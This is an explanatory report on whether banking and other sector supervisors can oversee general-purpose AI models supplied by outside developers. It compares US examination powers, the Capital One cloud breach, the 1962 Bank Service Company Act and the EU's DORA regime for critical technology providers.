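# Whether sector supervisors can oversee general-purpose AI embedded across their industries

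## What sector supervisors do and what general-purpose AI changes

A sector supervisor is a public body that oversees the firms in one industry, such as banking, insurance or medical devices. Most sector supervisors took their present form long before companies sold access to large language models. A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into many products. Banks, insurers and hospitals now run parts of their business on a small number of these models, which come from companies that no bank, insurance or hospital supervisor licenses. Governments can leave oversight of this AI to the supervisors of the firms that use it, or they can set up a dedicated AI authority, a public body whose main task is to oversee AI across industries.

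The argument is at least ten years old. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) found two faults in how the US government handled AI: its experts were scattered across many agencies, and there were too few of them overall. The Department of Transportation, for example, had to bring in NASA to help investigate reports that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own. Brundage and Bryson considered some of the scatter "inevitable and desirable", since many agencies have their own AI questions to settle. Their examples included driverless cars, drones and search engines. Single commercial models embedded in thousands of firms came later and have made these problems harder to solve.

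### How a bank supervisor works

The method is most fully developed in banking, where it begins with a licence. In the United States, a bank's charter largely determines its primary supervisor, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* explains. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the state-chartered banks. *The ABCs of Banking Law* (Stoker, 2026) calls this "cradle to grave" supervision because it lasts from when a bank is chartered to when a failed bank is wound up.

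Supervisors gather information through reports and examinations. Banks file periodic reports on their finances, and examiners, who are the supervisor's own inspectors, visit the banks. The statute on national banks lets an examiner "make a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. In the usual sequence, as the Federal Reserve describes it, examiners choose a topic, mostly by where they think the risk lies, and send the bank a list of the documents and people they want to see. They read the documents, test processes, meet the managers and then send a written assessment. If they have found a weakness that threatens the bank's soundness, the assessment contains a "matter requiring attention", which is a direction to fix it, and the bank replies with a plan. Examiners come back later to check that the fix works. They can also run a horizontal examination,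 in which they examine the same question at several banks at once, and this may be their most useful tool for AI that many banks share.

Bank examiners' findings are confidential. They belong to the examiners' agency, and a bank that discloses them without permission risks enforcement action, as Stoker notes. Disclosure rules apply even between agencies that supervise the same bank. If hospitals use the same model as a bank, their regulator has no obvious way to learn what bank examiners found out about it.

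A bank that is slow to comply can expect a lower supervisory rating and then an enforcement action. The action may be as mild as a commitment letter, while formal actions include cease-and-desist orders, orders to repay customers, bans on individuals, and fines in three tiers. The lowest tier requires only a violation of a law, an order or a written agreement. The middle tier also requires something further, such as reckless and unsafe conduct that causes more than minimal loss. The top tier covers people and banks that knowingly or recklessly cause a substantial loss.

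### Where the powers stop

All of this applies to the bank, but the AI it uses usually comes from companies further up the supply chain. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025): chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. Supervisors can follow the companies more easily than the layers.

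| Company | What it does | Examples | A bank supervisor's usual powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and releases it or sells access to it | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral | Normally none |
| Cloud host | Runs the model on its own computers | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Indirect, with direct oversight in some jurisdictions |
| Software vendor | Builds the model into a product | Makers of customer-service or fraud-detection tools | Mostly indirect, through the bank's contract |
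| Deployer | Uses the product in its own business | A bank | Licence, reports, examination, orders, fines |

One company can fill several rows, as Google does. A supervisor's legal authority normally reaches the deployer but not the deployer's suppliers. The OCC (2026), for example, explicitly limited the new standards it announced for examiners' findings to institutions that the agencies supervise. However, some US law lets bank supervisors look at services that a supplier performs for a bank, and the EU and Britain can now directly oversee a "critical third party", a supplier on which the financial system depends. Where supervisors lack such powers, they expect the bank to vet its suppliers, write proper contracts and monitor them, and they fault the bank if it doesn't.

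That arrangement works well enough for a payroll processor but less well for general-purpose models. Suppose a bank buys a tool that drafts loan assessments, and an examiner finds that the drafts understate the debts of self-employed applicants. The examiner can direct the bank to fix this. The bank can rewrite its instructions to the tool, add a human check, perhaps train the model a little further on its own cases, or stop using it. But it cannot rebuild the model, and what the model gets wrong, what it refuses and how readily it invents facts depend largely on training that finished before the bank bought the tool. Most banks cannot build their own model either. According to the FSB, cost and scarce talent mean that the choice is often between using one of these models and using no generative AI at all. The FSB also says that firms have only a limited ability to monitor AI companies and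 often get pre-trained models without any formal contract.

The same model is also used in other banks and other industries. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and financial authorities, and found that 76% of the industry respondents used OpenAI's models. Many used models from several developers (57% named Google, 35% Anthropic), so a failure at OpenAI would not necessarily stop all of them from operating. Their shared reliance still creates concentration risk, the danger that many firms depend on one supplier and suffer together if it fails. A flaw in a widely used model could affect lending, insurance claims and patient notes in the same week, and each supervisor would see only the cases in its own sector.

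Updates spread the same way. Most of finance uses models hosted by vendors, so a new version can change the behaviour of thousands of products at once without any decision by the deployers. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that because vendors update frontier models (the most capable models of the moment) continuously, a bank's traditional checks before deployment have become "nearly impossible". This somewhat overstates the problem, because developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version for a while, and a bank that runs an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public, on its own machines chooses when to change it.

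How much of this already touches important business is less clear. The FSB reports that in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct supervisor, firms rated only about 12% of their foundation model uses as highly material. In the same survey, the three largest model providers made up 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. These figures are old for a field that changes this quickly. In the Cambridge survey, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026, 52% of industry respondents were at least piloting agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

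### Two positions, and one between them

People who would leave AI oversight to sector supervisors argue that its harms, such as a wrongly refused loan or a missed tumour, are ones those supervisors already understand. Someone who has spent a career on lending can recognise a bad credit decision whatever software produced it. The law is also largely in place. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, notes that financial rules in OECD countries are broadly technology-neutral and concludes that good oversight is "more about better supervision than new regulation". Its example is the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, in which firms deploy an AI system under controlled conditions in a live market while the FCA's regulatory and technical staff review their testing, monitoring and governance and point out gaps.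 The FCA wrote no new AI rules for the programme. It also does not test the system itself, so responsibility stays with the firm.

Speed also favors this side, since a new agency needs a statute, a budget and staff before it can act. The White House took this position in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which told Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards.

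There is a case for a dedicated authority that oversees AI developers. Few people can evaluate a frontier model properly, and they earn far more in industry than in government, as Brundage and Bryson complained in 2016. If they were spread over a dozen agencies, each agency would have too few to do the work. An authority with powers over developers could ask for a flaw to be fixed once, at the source, whereas sector supervisors must press thousands of deployers to press their vendors. It could also notice when odd failures in hospitals and at insurers come from the same flaw. Hammer (2024), in *Navigating the Neural Network*, a paper on AI in finance, accepts that existing rules may cover matters such as consumer protection, but suggests that AI-specific rules, and perhaps AI-specific regulators, may better suit many other problems, such as those raised by foundation models. The idea also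 has current advocates, notably in Britain.

Two bank trade groups, the BPI and IIB, lend some support to the premise. They told the FSB that systemic risks from AI are just as likely to arise outside banking, and that any intervention should therefore cover critical infrastructure generally. If they are right, no bank supervisor can see all of the risk, though the groups were arguing against extra rules for banks and did not ask for an AI authority.

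Much of the disagreement is about where failures arise. A central authority would be examining the wrong thing if most serious failures arise in the use, as when a badly run lending department uses a sound model. If they arise in the model, bank examiners will keep sending directions to people who cannot carry them out. Both kinds of failure happen, so some take a middle position, in which a central body supports the sector supervisors and leaves their powers unchanged. Brundage and Bryson suggested a body of this sort, building on a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Calo. Their Federal AI and Robotics Commission would coordinate policy and build up expertise, while agencies kept their own experts.

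In *From principles to practice*, Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), of Italy's central bank, propose a less elaborate arrangement than that. They call it impractical for each authority to tackle AI alone and suggest that supervisors share what they know through standing forums like the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Their worst case is that firms notice how little their supervisors can follow and take bigger risks as a result. A forum helps with that, but it gives nobody power over a developer, which is the middle position's main weakness.

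In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, the researcher Brent Mittelstadt told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he could imagine both models, a general regulator and sector regulators, working, provided that the regulator had enough expertise and resources and that legislators were open to reforming the sector rules. He leaned towards a general regulator for questions about data and sector regulators for problems specific to one kind of AI.

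### Expertise, information and legal reach

Three tests make those conditions concrete enough to apply to a real supervisor.

**Expertise** is the ability of a supervisor's staff, or people it can readily call on, to judge what a model does and whether a firm's controls on it work. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 40% of industry respondents reported advanced AI adoption, compared with 20% of the 130 financial authorities. Using AI is only a rough proxy for being able to inspect it. Perhaps more telling, 48% of the authorities named a lack of AI training, and 47% a lack of talent, as obstacles to their own adoption.

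Supervisors need to know which models their firms use and for what, and to hear of failures in time to act. The published evidence conflicts on how many authorities collect data on AI adoption. *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (Global News, 2026) reports that only 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collect such data, and that 43% have no plans to start within two years. Yet in the FSB's survey of early 2025, a large majority of authorities said they did collect it. The results probably differ because the FSB had 28 responses, mostly from authorities in large economies, while the Cambridge researchers surveyed authorities worldwide. Even the FSB's better-equipped members mostly rely on occasional surveys that firms may decline to answer and that generally leave out the AI suppliers.

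**Legal reach** is the set of companies and activities over which a supervisor has powers. The test is whether the supervisor can demand documents from a developer that supplies many firms, inspect it, or order a change. Without such powers, supervisors usually hold the deployer responsible for everything. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of authorities would place primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of industry respondents and 16% of vendors. The Cambridge researchers concede that this principle "becomes harder to apply" when a vendor provides and manages a more autonomous system. The BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, has said that the concentration of cloud and AI services in a few large technology firms strengthens the argument for acting on third parties.

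### Why most of the evidence comes from finance

Financial supervisors dealt early with many firms depending on the same supplier, when banks moved to the cloud, and they have years of experience with cyber risk. The FSB found that authorities have made more progress in monitoring dependence on AI suppliers than in monitoring any other AI-related weakness, often because they could use existing frameworks.

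Bank supervisors are also probably a best case. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes continuous examination of large US banks, with several examinations a year, and the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that some large banks may have examiners permanently on site. A second opinion piece, American Banker's *Increasing enforcement actions is a move in the wrong direction*, calls this access "regular and repetitive" and says the orders and fines behind it get banks' undivided attention. Few supervisors in other industries have comparable access. If bank supervisors cannot oversee the AI inside their firms, regulators with less access are unlikely to succeed, but success in banking would be only weak evidence that hospital regulators could do the same.

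American bank supervisors, however, now use these powers more sparingly. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises a joint final rule with the FDIC, under which examiners may issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual violation of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. Examiners can raise lesser concerns only as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. The OCC wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Poor testing of an AI tool tends to look like a process problem until somebody loses money, so fewer AI weaknesses will probably lead to a binding direction.

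The Federal Reserve did not join that rule but has been closing or downgrading older findings that fail its own revised standard. Large institutions had 457 findings outstanding at the end of 2025. In September 2026 the agencies also moved more small banks to an examination every 18 months (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). A vendor can replace the model behind a product several times in that span. International guidance fills little of the gap so far. The FSB issued sound practices on AI for financial firms in June 2026. It did not develop them for the risks of frontier models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), though some would help.

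## US bank regulators and the cloud since the Capital One breach

American bank regulators have had some power over banks' suppliers since 1962, when Congress passed the law now called the Bank Service Company Act. Banks wanted to share computers that few of them could afford alone, and the Act allowed them to own joint companies for jobs such as sorting cheques and posting interest. Congress wanted this work to remain subject to examination, so when a bank outsources a service that the Act covers, its regulator may regulate and examine the work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must also tell the regulator about the arrangement within thirty days.

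The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC examine the largest technology suppliers jointly through a coordinating council, the FFIEC. Under the FFIEC's *Administrative Guidelines* (2012), examiners use the same technology handbook for banks and suppliers, and the agencies may not charge the supplier for a joint examination. Many of these suppliers are core providers, whose software keeps a bank's accounts and processes its payments and loans. Fiserv, the largest core provider, told the OCC that it already faces annual examinations under the Bank Service Company Act, according to American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*.

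The power covers the service, not the company that supplies it, so regulators cannot license a supplier, set its capital requirements, or inspect its work for hospitals. Punishing an independent supplier is also harder than examining it. To fine one, regulators generally have to show that it knowingly or recklessly took part in a violation or an unsafe practice, and that this seriously harmed the bank or was likely to. They can also issue orders against suppliers, but rarely do. In April 2011 they jointly ordered Lender Processing Services, a mortgage contractor, to correct the way it prepared foreclosure documents.

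### The regulator that can only ask

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, and has no equivalent power to examine suppliers. Congress gave it one in 1998 to deal with the year 2000 computer bug and let it lapse at the end of 2001. Since then the NCUA has been able to examine suppliers only with their consent. American Banker reports that the three largest core providers serve more than 70% of banks and around half of credit unions. The NCUA therefore often has to ask for access to companies that bank examiners can inspect by right.

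In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked Congress to consider giving the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) authority over credit unions' technology suppliers. The same report, on cybersecurity at banks and credit unions, found weaknesses among regulators that already had this authority. Examiners with little or no technology training sometimes reviewed the smaller institutions, and the agencies did not collect their findings in a form that would reveal weaknesses common to many institutions. The GAO repeated its request in a May 2025 review of AI in financial services. It found that the NCUA lacked two tools for overseeing AI: authority over technology suppliers, and sufficiently detailed guidance on how credit unions should manage the risks of their models.

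In September 2026 the NCUA joined the bank regulators in proposing guidance on suppliers, which it had not done for the 2023 version. That may make expectations more consistent, but guidance to credit unions doesn't give the NCUA the right to examine anyone else, which only Congress can grant.

### How the Capital One breach happened

Capital One, one of the largest US banks, began moving its systems to Amazon Web Services around 2015, earlier than most of its competitors. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied a large store of its customer data. Prosecutors and security researchers later reconstructed the theft, which took advantage of several weaknesses in turn:

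1. Capital One ran a web application firewall, a filter for incoming web traffic, on a server it rented from Amazon. A mistake in the firewall's settings meant that an outsider could make it forward requests to addresses that only the server itself should have been able to reach.
2. One of those addresses belonged to Amazon's metadata service, from which a rented server fetches temporary credentials. Thompson sent a request through the firewall and got the firewall's own credentials back.
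3. Capital One had given the firewall wider permissions than it needed. With its credentials, Thompson could list the bank's storage folders, of which there were more than 700, and copy their contents.
4. The bank did not notice for almost four months. On 17 July 2019 a stranger emailed to warn that its data seemed to be on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, which included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. Thompson also obtained about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian social insurance numbers.

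Only part of what the regulators knew before the breach is public. The OCC's consent order of August 2020 describes weaknesses at Capital One going back to 2015. The bank had not properly assessed the risks before it moved to the cloud, and its network controls, safeguards against data loss and handling of alerts were inadequate. Internal auditors missed many of these weaknesses, and the board did not hold managers to account for some that the auditors did raise. The order does not describe what the OCC's own examiners found in those years, and their reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the examiners missed the problem or saw it and failed to get it fixed in time.

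Regulators were beginning to look at Amazon too. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon site in Virginia that April, after the theft but before anyone had discovered it. Amazon staff escorted the examiners and showed them some documents on Amazon's laptops but did not let them take copies, which is far less access than examiners have at a bank. The examiners were mainly interested in whether Amazon's systems would keep running, so even with more access they would probably not have found a fault in one customer's firewall.

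### Why the bank paid and Amazon did not

The OCC fined Capital One $80 million, just over five days of the bank's 2019 profit, and ordered it to improve its controls. The Federal Reserve issued a separate order to the parent company but did not fine it. Neither regulator announced any action against Amazon.

Under cloud contracts, the provider protects the buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer sets its own access rules and configures what it installs. Amazon pointed out in an August 2019 letter to Senator Ron Wyden that Capital One was responsible for both the firewall and its permissions. Capital One could have prevented the theft without Amazon's help, and a regulator would have struggled to show that Amazon had acted knowingly or recklessly.

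Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren thought Amazon shared the blame, and in October 2019 they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They argued that the trick Thompson used was well known and that Google and Microsoft had already protected their metadata services against it. Amazon's service would answer a simple forwarded request. In November 2019 Amazon introduced a version that is much harder to exploit, but customers could keep using the old one.

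The fine was justified, since a bank that moves its customers' data to rented machines has to know how to secure them. But it dealt with only part of the problem. Thompson had scanned Amazon's customers for the same kind of mistake and, according to prosecutors, took data from more than 30 organisations. When so many customers make the same mistake, a safer default at the supplier prevents more harm than fining them one by one. No bank regulator publicly required Amazon to make its defaults safer, and the victims that weren't banks had no bank examiner to ask for it. The regulators issued a joint statement on cloud security in April 2020, but they addressed it to banks and added no new expectations.

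Since 2022, a federal rule has required banks to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours, and suppliers to alert their bank customers as soon as possible when an incident disrupts services for four hours or more. The regulators based the rule partly on the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. It helps with outages, but it depends on the supplier noticing that something has gone wrong, and nobody noticed the Capital One breach at the time.

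### What the Treasury found in 2023

In February 2023 the US Treasury published *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*, which neither encouraged nor discouraged cloud use. The report accepted that a cloud provider can be more secure than a bank's own data centre, but raised several concerns. In July 2024 the Treasury and an industry council published documents in response, prepared with regulators and cloud companies.

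| Subject | The Treasury's concern in 2023 | Main response by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A failure at one of a few large providers could hit many firms, and authorities lacked the data to judge how badly | A steering group of regulators, and work on sharing information and coordinating examinations of cloud providers |
| Bargaining power | Smaller firms in particular had little room to negotiate contracts | A guide to the issues firms should raise in cloud contracts |
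| Transparency | Providers told firms too little about incidents, controls and their own dependencies | Recommended practices for what providers should disclose and let customers monitor |
| Staff skills | Firms were short of people and tools to set up cloud services safely | A roadmap for moving to the cloud and an updated list of controls |

These responses are voluntary. A good list of contract terms does little for a bank if the provider can decline all of them, and a bank still needs engineers to follow a roadmap. Some signs suggest that little has changed for smaller banks. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their technology provider. Many could not say what software the provider runs.

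Concentration has proved the hardest of these to act on. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, wrote in December 2024 that regulators can have "low visibility" into which suppliers financial firms share. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted Venmo, Robinhood and Coinbase, along with many companies outside finance. Unlike the EU and Britain, the United States still has no procedure for designating critical third parties. Within weeks of the Capital One announcement, two members of Congress had urged regulators to designate the large cloud providers under a law meant for payment and clearing systems.

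### The September 2026 proposals

In November 2025 the OCC returned to the subject with its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers*, which records complaints from small banks about long contracts, expensive exits, and bills so confusing that staff spend hours looking for errors. Some suppliers impose non-disclosure agreements that prevent banks from comparing prices and terms. According to a survey the OCC cites, the largest core provider served 42% of US depository institutions in 2022.

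In the consultation, banks and their trade groups asked for closer supervision of their suppliers. *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that customers called core providers a "bottleneck". The American Bankers Association asked regulators to examine suppliers directly more often, publish data on their outages, and support common standards for AI suppliers covering training data, testing and bias. Banks have an interest in passing this work to regulators, but they have a point that regulators are better able to do it. Fiserv, a core provider, replied that it already has enough oversight and that a public database of complaints would distort competition.

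Badri Sridhar, a consultant who helps banks meet regulatory requirements, told Banking Dive that on at least three occasions he had informed a core provider that its software broke a rule, and its compliance team had disagreed. He won the argument each time, but said a bank without such expertise might take the provider's word. Sridhar had seen regulators "come down on the banks" but had not necessarily seen them do the same to core providers. He also said the provider is not always at fault, because banks add their own code on top of its system.

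The regulators responded on 11 September 2026 with two documents, listed separately in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026). One is proposed guidance on managing suppliers of all kinds, and the other is a statement on how the agencies will supervise certain services that core providers sell to community banks. Press coverage partly mixed up the two, and *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) describes a proposed rule. The regulators want more oversight of core providers, which they say sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their due diligence, the checks a bank makes before and after signing a contract.

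The proposed guidance would replace the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued by the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, and like that document it would be non-binding. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies would drop the detailed lists of what to consider in contracts and monitoring, along with the category of "critical activities" that called for stricter oversight. Banks would concentrate on relationships whose disruption could cause non-trivial legal violations or material financial harm, and examiners would give weight to a bank's own "reasonable judgment" about risk. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities.

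Two of these changes are poorly suited to general-purpose AI. First, the 2023 guidance expects a bank to keep an inventory of all its suppliers, but the proposal would let it leave out many low-risk ones, such as those that help with administrative or clerical tasks. Banks often start using language models for such tasks, and a model that drafts emails in the spring may be summarising loan files by the autumn. A bank that never listed the supplier is less likely to notice the change, and its examiner has one fewer record to consult. Second, each bank would judge only the harm to itself. A thousand banks could each reasonably decide that they can manage without a certain model for a few days, without anyone considering what would happen if they all lost it at once.

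The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the regulators' complaint that core providers tell banks too little. It would let a bank accept a young technology company that cannot share certain information or allow visits, provided that other factors make up for it. The regulators argue that the old guidance discouraged banks from trying new suppliers and so helped keep the dominant ones in place. That is plausible for a start-up competing with Fiserv. The leading AI developers are also fairly young, but their bargaining position is closer to Fiserv's, and a bank that excuses them from answering questions gives up the little leverage it has.

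The agencies have since extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Two related plans could do more to improve information sharing. The FDIC wants an independent body to set standards and help certify that suppliers meet them, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). This would spare thousands of banks from asking the same company the same questions. The OCC has proposed letting banks share confidential examination findings with their suppliers without asking permission first, as Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* explains. A developer could then at least read what an examiner had found wrong with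 its model.

### Could the 1962 Act reach an AI developer?

The OCC seems to think the Act covers AI suppliers to some extent. In its 2025 request, it listed artificial intelligence, along with cloud storage and processing, among the functions that "essential" suppliers provide, and reminded those suppliers that regulators can examine "certain services they perform for a bank". It did not specify which services, and for AI the answer depends largely on how the bank gets the model.

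The case for examining the developer is strongest when a bank buys access directly from it. If the bank sends loan files to the developer's model and receives summaries, the service is close to the clerical and statistical work that Congress had in mind, and the developer performs it anew with every request. An examiner could reasonably ask about outages, who can read the bank's data, and how the developer tests a new version before moving the bank to it.

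It is less certain that the Act covers training. Regulators could argue that the Act puts the supplier in the bank's position, and that examiners would want to see how a bank trained its own model. The developer could reply that it trained the model for everybody, before this bank was a customer, and that the only service it performs for the bank is answering requests. The developer's reading looks closer to the wording of the Act, except where the developer has adapted a model for the bank. If that reading prevails, examiners could inspect how the model is delivered but not how it was trained, which determines most of its behaviour.

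The case for examining a model's developer is even weaker when a bank buys access through a cloud. Amazon and Microsoft both sell access to other companies' models, and they usually run the models on their own machines without showing the developer what the bank sends. The cloud host then performs the service, and regulators can examine the host. The developer has supplied a component, much as a chip maker has. The Act covers work that a bank arranges "by contract or otherwise", which may be broad enough to include a subcontractor, but the subcontractor still has to be doing something for the bank. If the bank runs an open-weight model itself, there may be no outside service to examine.

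Many small banks will get AI inside products from their core providers, which regulators already examine. Examiners could ask a provider such as Fiserv how it chose a model, how it tests updates and whether it could switch to another model. If the answers are unsatisfactory, they can press Fiserv, which serves thousands of banks and is more likely to get a response from a developer than any one of them. This is probably the most practical use of the Act for AI, and it requires no new law.

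Even if bank regulators' powers were read broadly, they would not be enough to correct a flaw in the model itself. Regulators could press a developer to change the service it provides to banks, but the developer could respond by adding a filter for bank customers or by no longer selling to them. Either way, the flaw would remain in the model that hospitals and insurers use.

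## The EU's direct oversight of technology suppliers to finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, gives the EU a procedure for identifying the suppliers on which its whole financial system depends. The United States has no such procedure. Under DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities can designate a technology company as a critical third party and oversee it directly. One authority is responsible for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets.

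Under direct oversight, a public body asks the supplier for documents, inspects it and tells it what to improve, instead of relying on thousands of customers to do so. The customers keep their own duties. Incident figures support this approach. According to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*, the authorities attributed almost a third of the major technology incidents that firms reported in 2025 to failures involving third parties, although third parties here include other financial firms and suppliers within a firm's own group.

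### From contract registers to designation

The process begins with financial firms, which DORA requires to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services and to mark those that support a "critical or important" function. At least once a year, firms report to their own supervisor on new contracts and the kinds of provider involved. They must also hand over the full register if the supervisor asks for it.

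DORA also prescribes some terms of suppliers' contracts with financial firms. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier and copy important documents on site. It must also provide for a transition period if the firm leaves. Many small American banks have no right to audit their suppliers.

The authorities use the registers to identify critical providers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out two steps for doing this. A provider must meet all the numerical tests in the first step before the authorities go on to the second, which relies mostly on judgement.

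| Criterion | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a failure | In at least one category of financial firm, the provider supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms, and these hold 10% or more of the category's assets | How badly a stoppage would hit those firms, and how far the provider relies on the same subcontractors |
| Importance of the customers | Customers include one global systemically important institution, three other systemically important ones, or one of the latter with an importance score above 3,000. A similar test covers systemic firms other than banks | How far those customers depend on each other |
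| Critical functions | No separate threshold | Whether the service is critical to the firms' activities |
| Difficulty of replacement | In at least one category, 10% or more of the firms have no alternative provider with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move | Whether real alternatives exist, given market shares and the complexity of the technology |

Suppose the EU has 2,000 insurers and an AI developer sells to them. To meet the EU's tests for direct oversight, the developer would need at least 200 of them to use its model for critical or important functions, and those insurers would have to hold a tenth of all insurers' assets. In some category of firm, a tenth would also have to lack an alternative or find it very hard to switch. That last test may keep developers off the EU's list the longest, since many firms already use models from several developers. Switching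 is still harder than this suggests, because a firm has to redo the instructions, tests and approvals it built around the old model. The requirement that the use be important also matters, since British firms rated few of their uses as important in 2024.

The authorities may work from data that firms supplied by the end of the previous year. This delay hardly matters for cloud hosting, where contracts last for years, but the AI market could change in that time, leaving the list out of date.

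A provider that the authorities assess as critical has six weeks from being notified to object with a reasoned statement. If the authorities designate it anyway, oversight starts within a month of the designation notice, and the provider must tell its financial customers. A designated company from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within twelve months, or financial firms can no longer use it. Companies not on the list can apply to join, and the authorities must decide within six months.

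### The first nineteen providers

The European Supervisory Authorities carried out their first assessment between April and November 2025, according to their *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). They announced the result on 18 November (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025), and their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 critical third-party providers. Five are large cloud and computing companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Equinix and InterXion run data centres, while Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange are telecoms companies. Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services build or run systems for other companies. SAP and FIS sell business and banking software, and Bloomberg and the data arm of the London Stock Exchange Group supply market data.

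A-Team Insight, a trade publication, thought the list mostly confirmed what capital-markets firms expected. But on the day it came out, a fault at Cloudflare, a network company not on the list, disrupted websites around the world. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) cites the outage as a sign of how much depends on companies further down the supply chain. The law firm suggests that the overseers may be able to monitor such companies by checking how the designated providers handle their subcontractors.

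No company is on the list solely for developing AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all train models, but they almost certainly qualified through their cloud and computing services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year, but *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 3 December 2026) still described the November 2025 designations as current.

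The overseers get a partial view of AI through the cloud companies. If a bank uses Google's model through Google Cloud, the developer and the designated provider belong to the same group. If it uses Anthropic's model through Amazon, the overseers can examine how Amazon hosts and secures the model and ask Amazon about the companies it relies on, but they cannot inspect Anthropic.

### Who the overseers are and what they can demand

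Each designated provider has a lead overseer, the one of the three authorities responsible for the largest share of its financial customers' assets. A joint examination team assists the lead overseer. The team's staff come from the three authorities and the customers' supervisors. DORA requires them to have expertise in information technology and operational risk, and does not mention AI.

PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the authorities' own supervisors for this work at about 30 from 2026, fewer than two for each provider. National supervisors also contribute staff, as does the European Central Bank (ECB), which has a dedicated team, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). Even so, the team that has to understand a company like Microsoft may be smaller than the one an American supervisor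 assigns to a single large bank.

Their formal powers are considerable:

| Power | What the lead overseer can do | If the provider does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Demand contracts, policies, security audits and incident reports | Daily penalty, provided that the overseer made the demand by formal decision |
| Investigations | Examine and copy records, and summon the provider's representatives to explain them | Daily penalty |
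| Inspections | Enter business premises, and seal premises and records during the inspection | Daily penalty, and a warning that supervisors may make customers end their contracts |
| Follow-up reports | Ask what the provider has done about earlier recommendations | Daily penalty |
| Recommendations | Propose changes to security, software updates, contract terms or subcontracting | No penalty |

Unlike the Federal Reserve examiners who visited Amazon in 2019, an EU examination team could take certified copies of what it saw, and Amazon would risk a penalty if it refused.

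The lead overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the country's own authorities do not object. Otherwise, it must rely on the facts and documents it has. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. This gap is bigger for AI because the leading Western developers do most of their training and testing in the United States. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at the Dutch central bank, said in Bloomberg's *AI Raises Big Tech’s Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025) that using more AI also means relying more on companies outside Europe.

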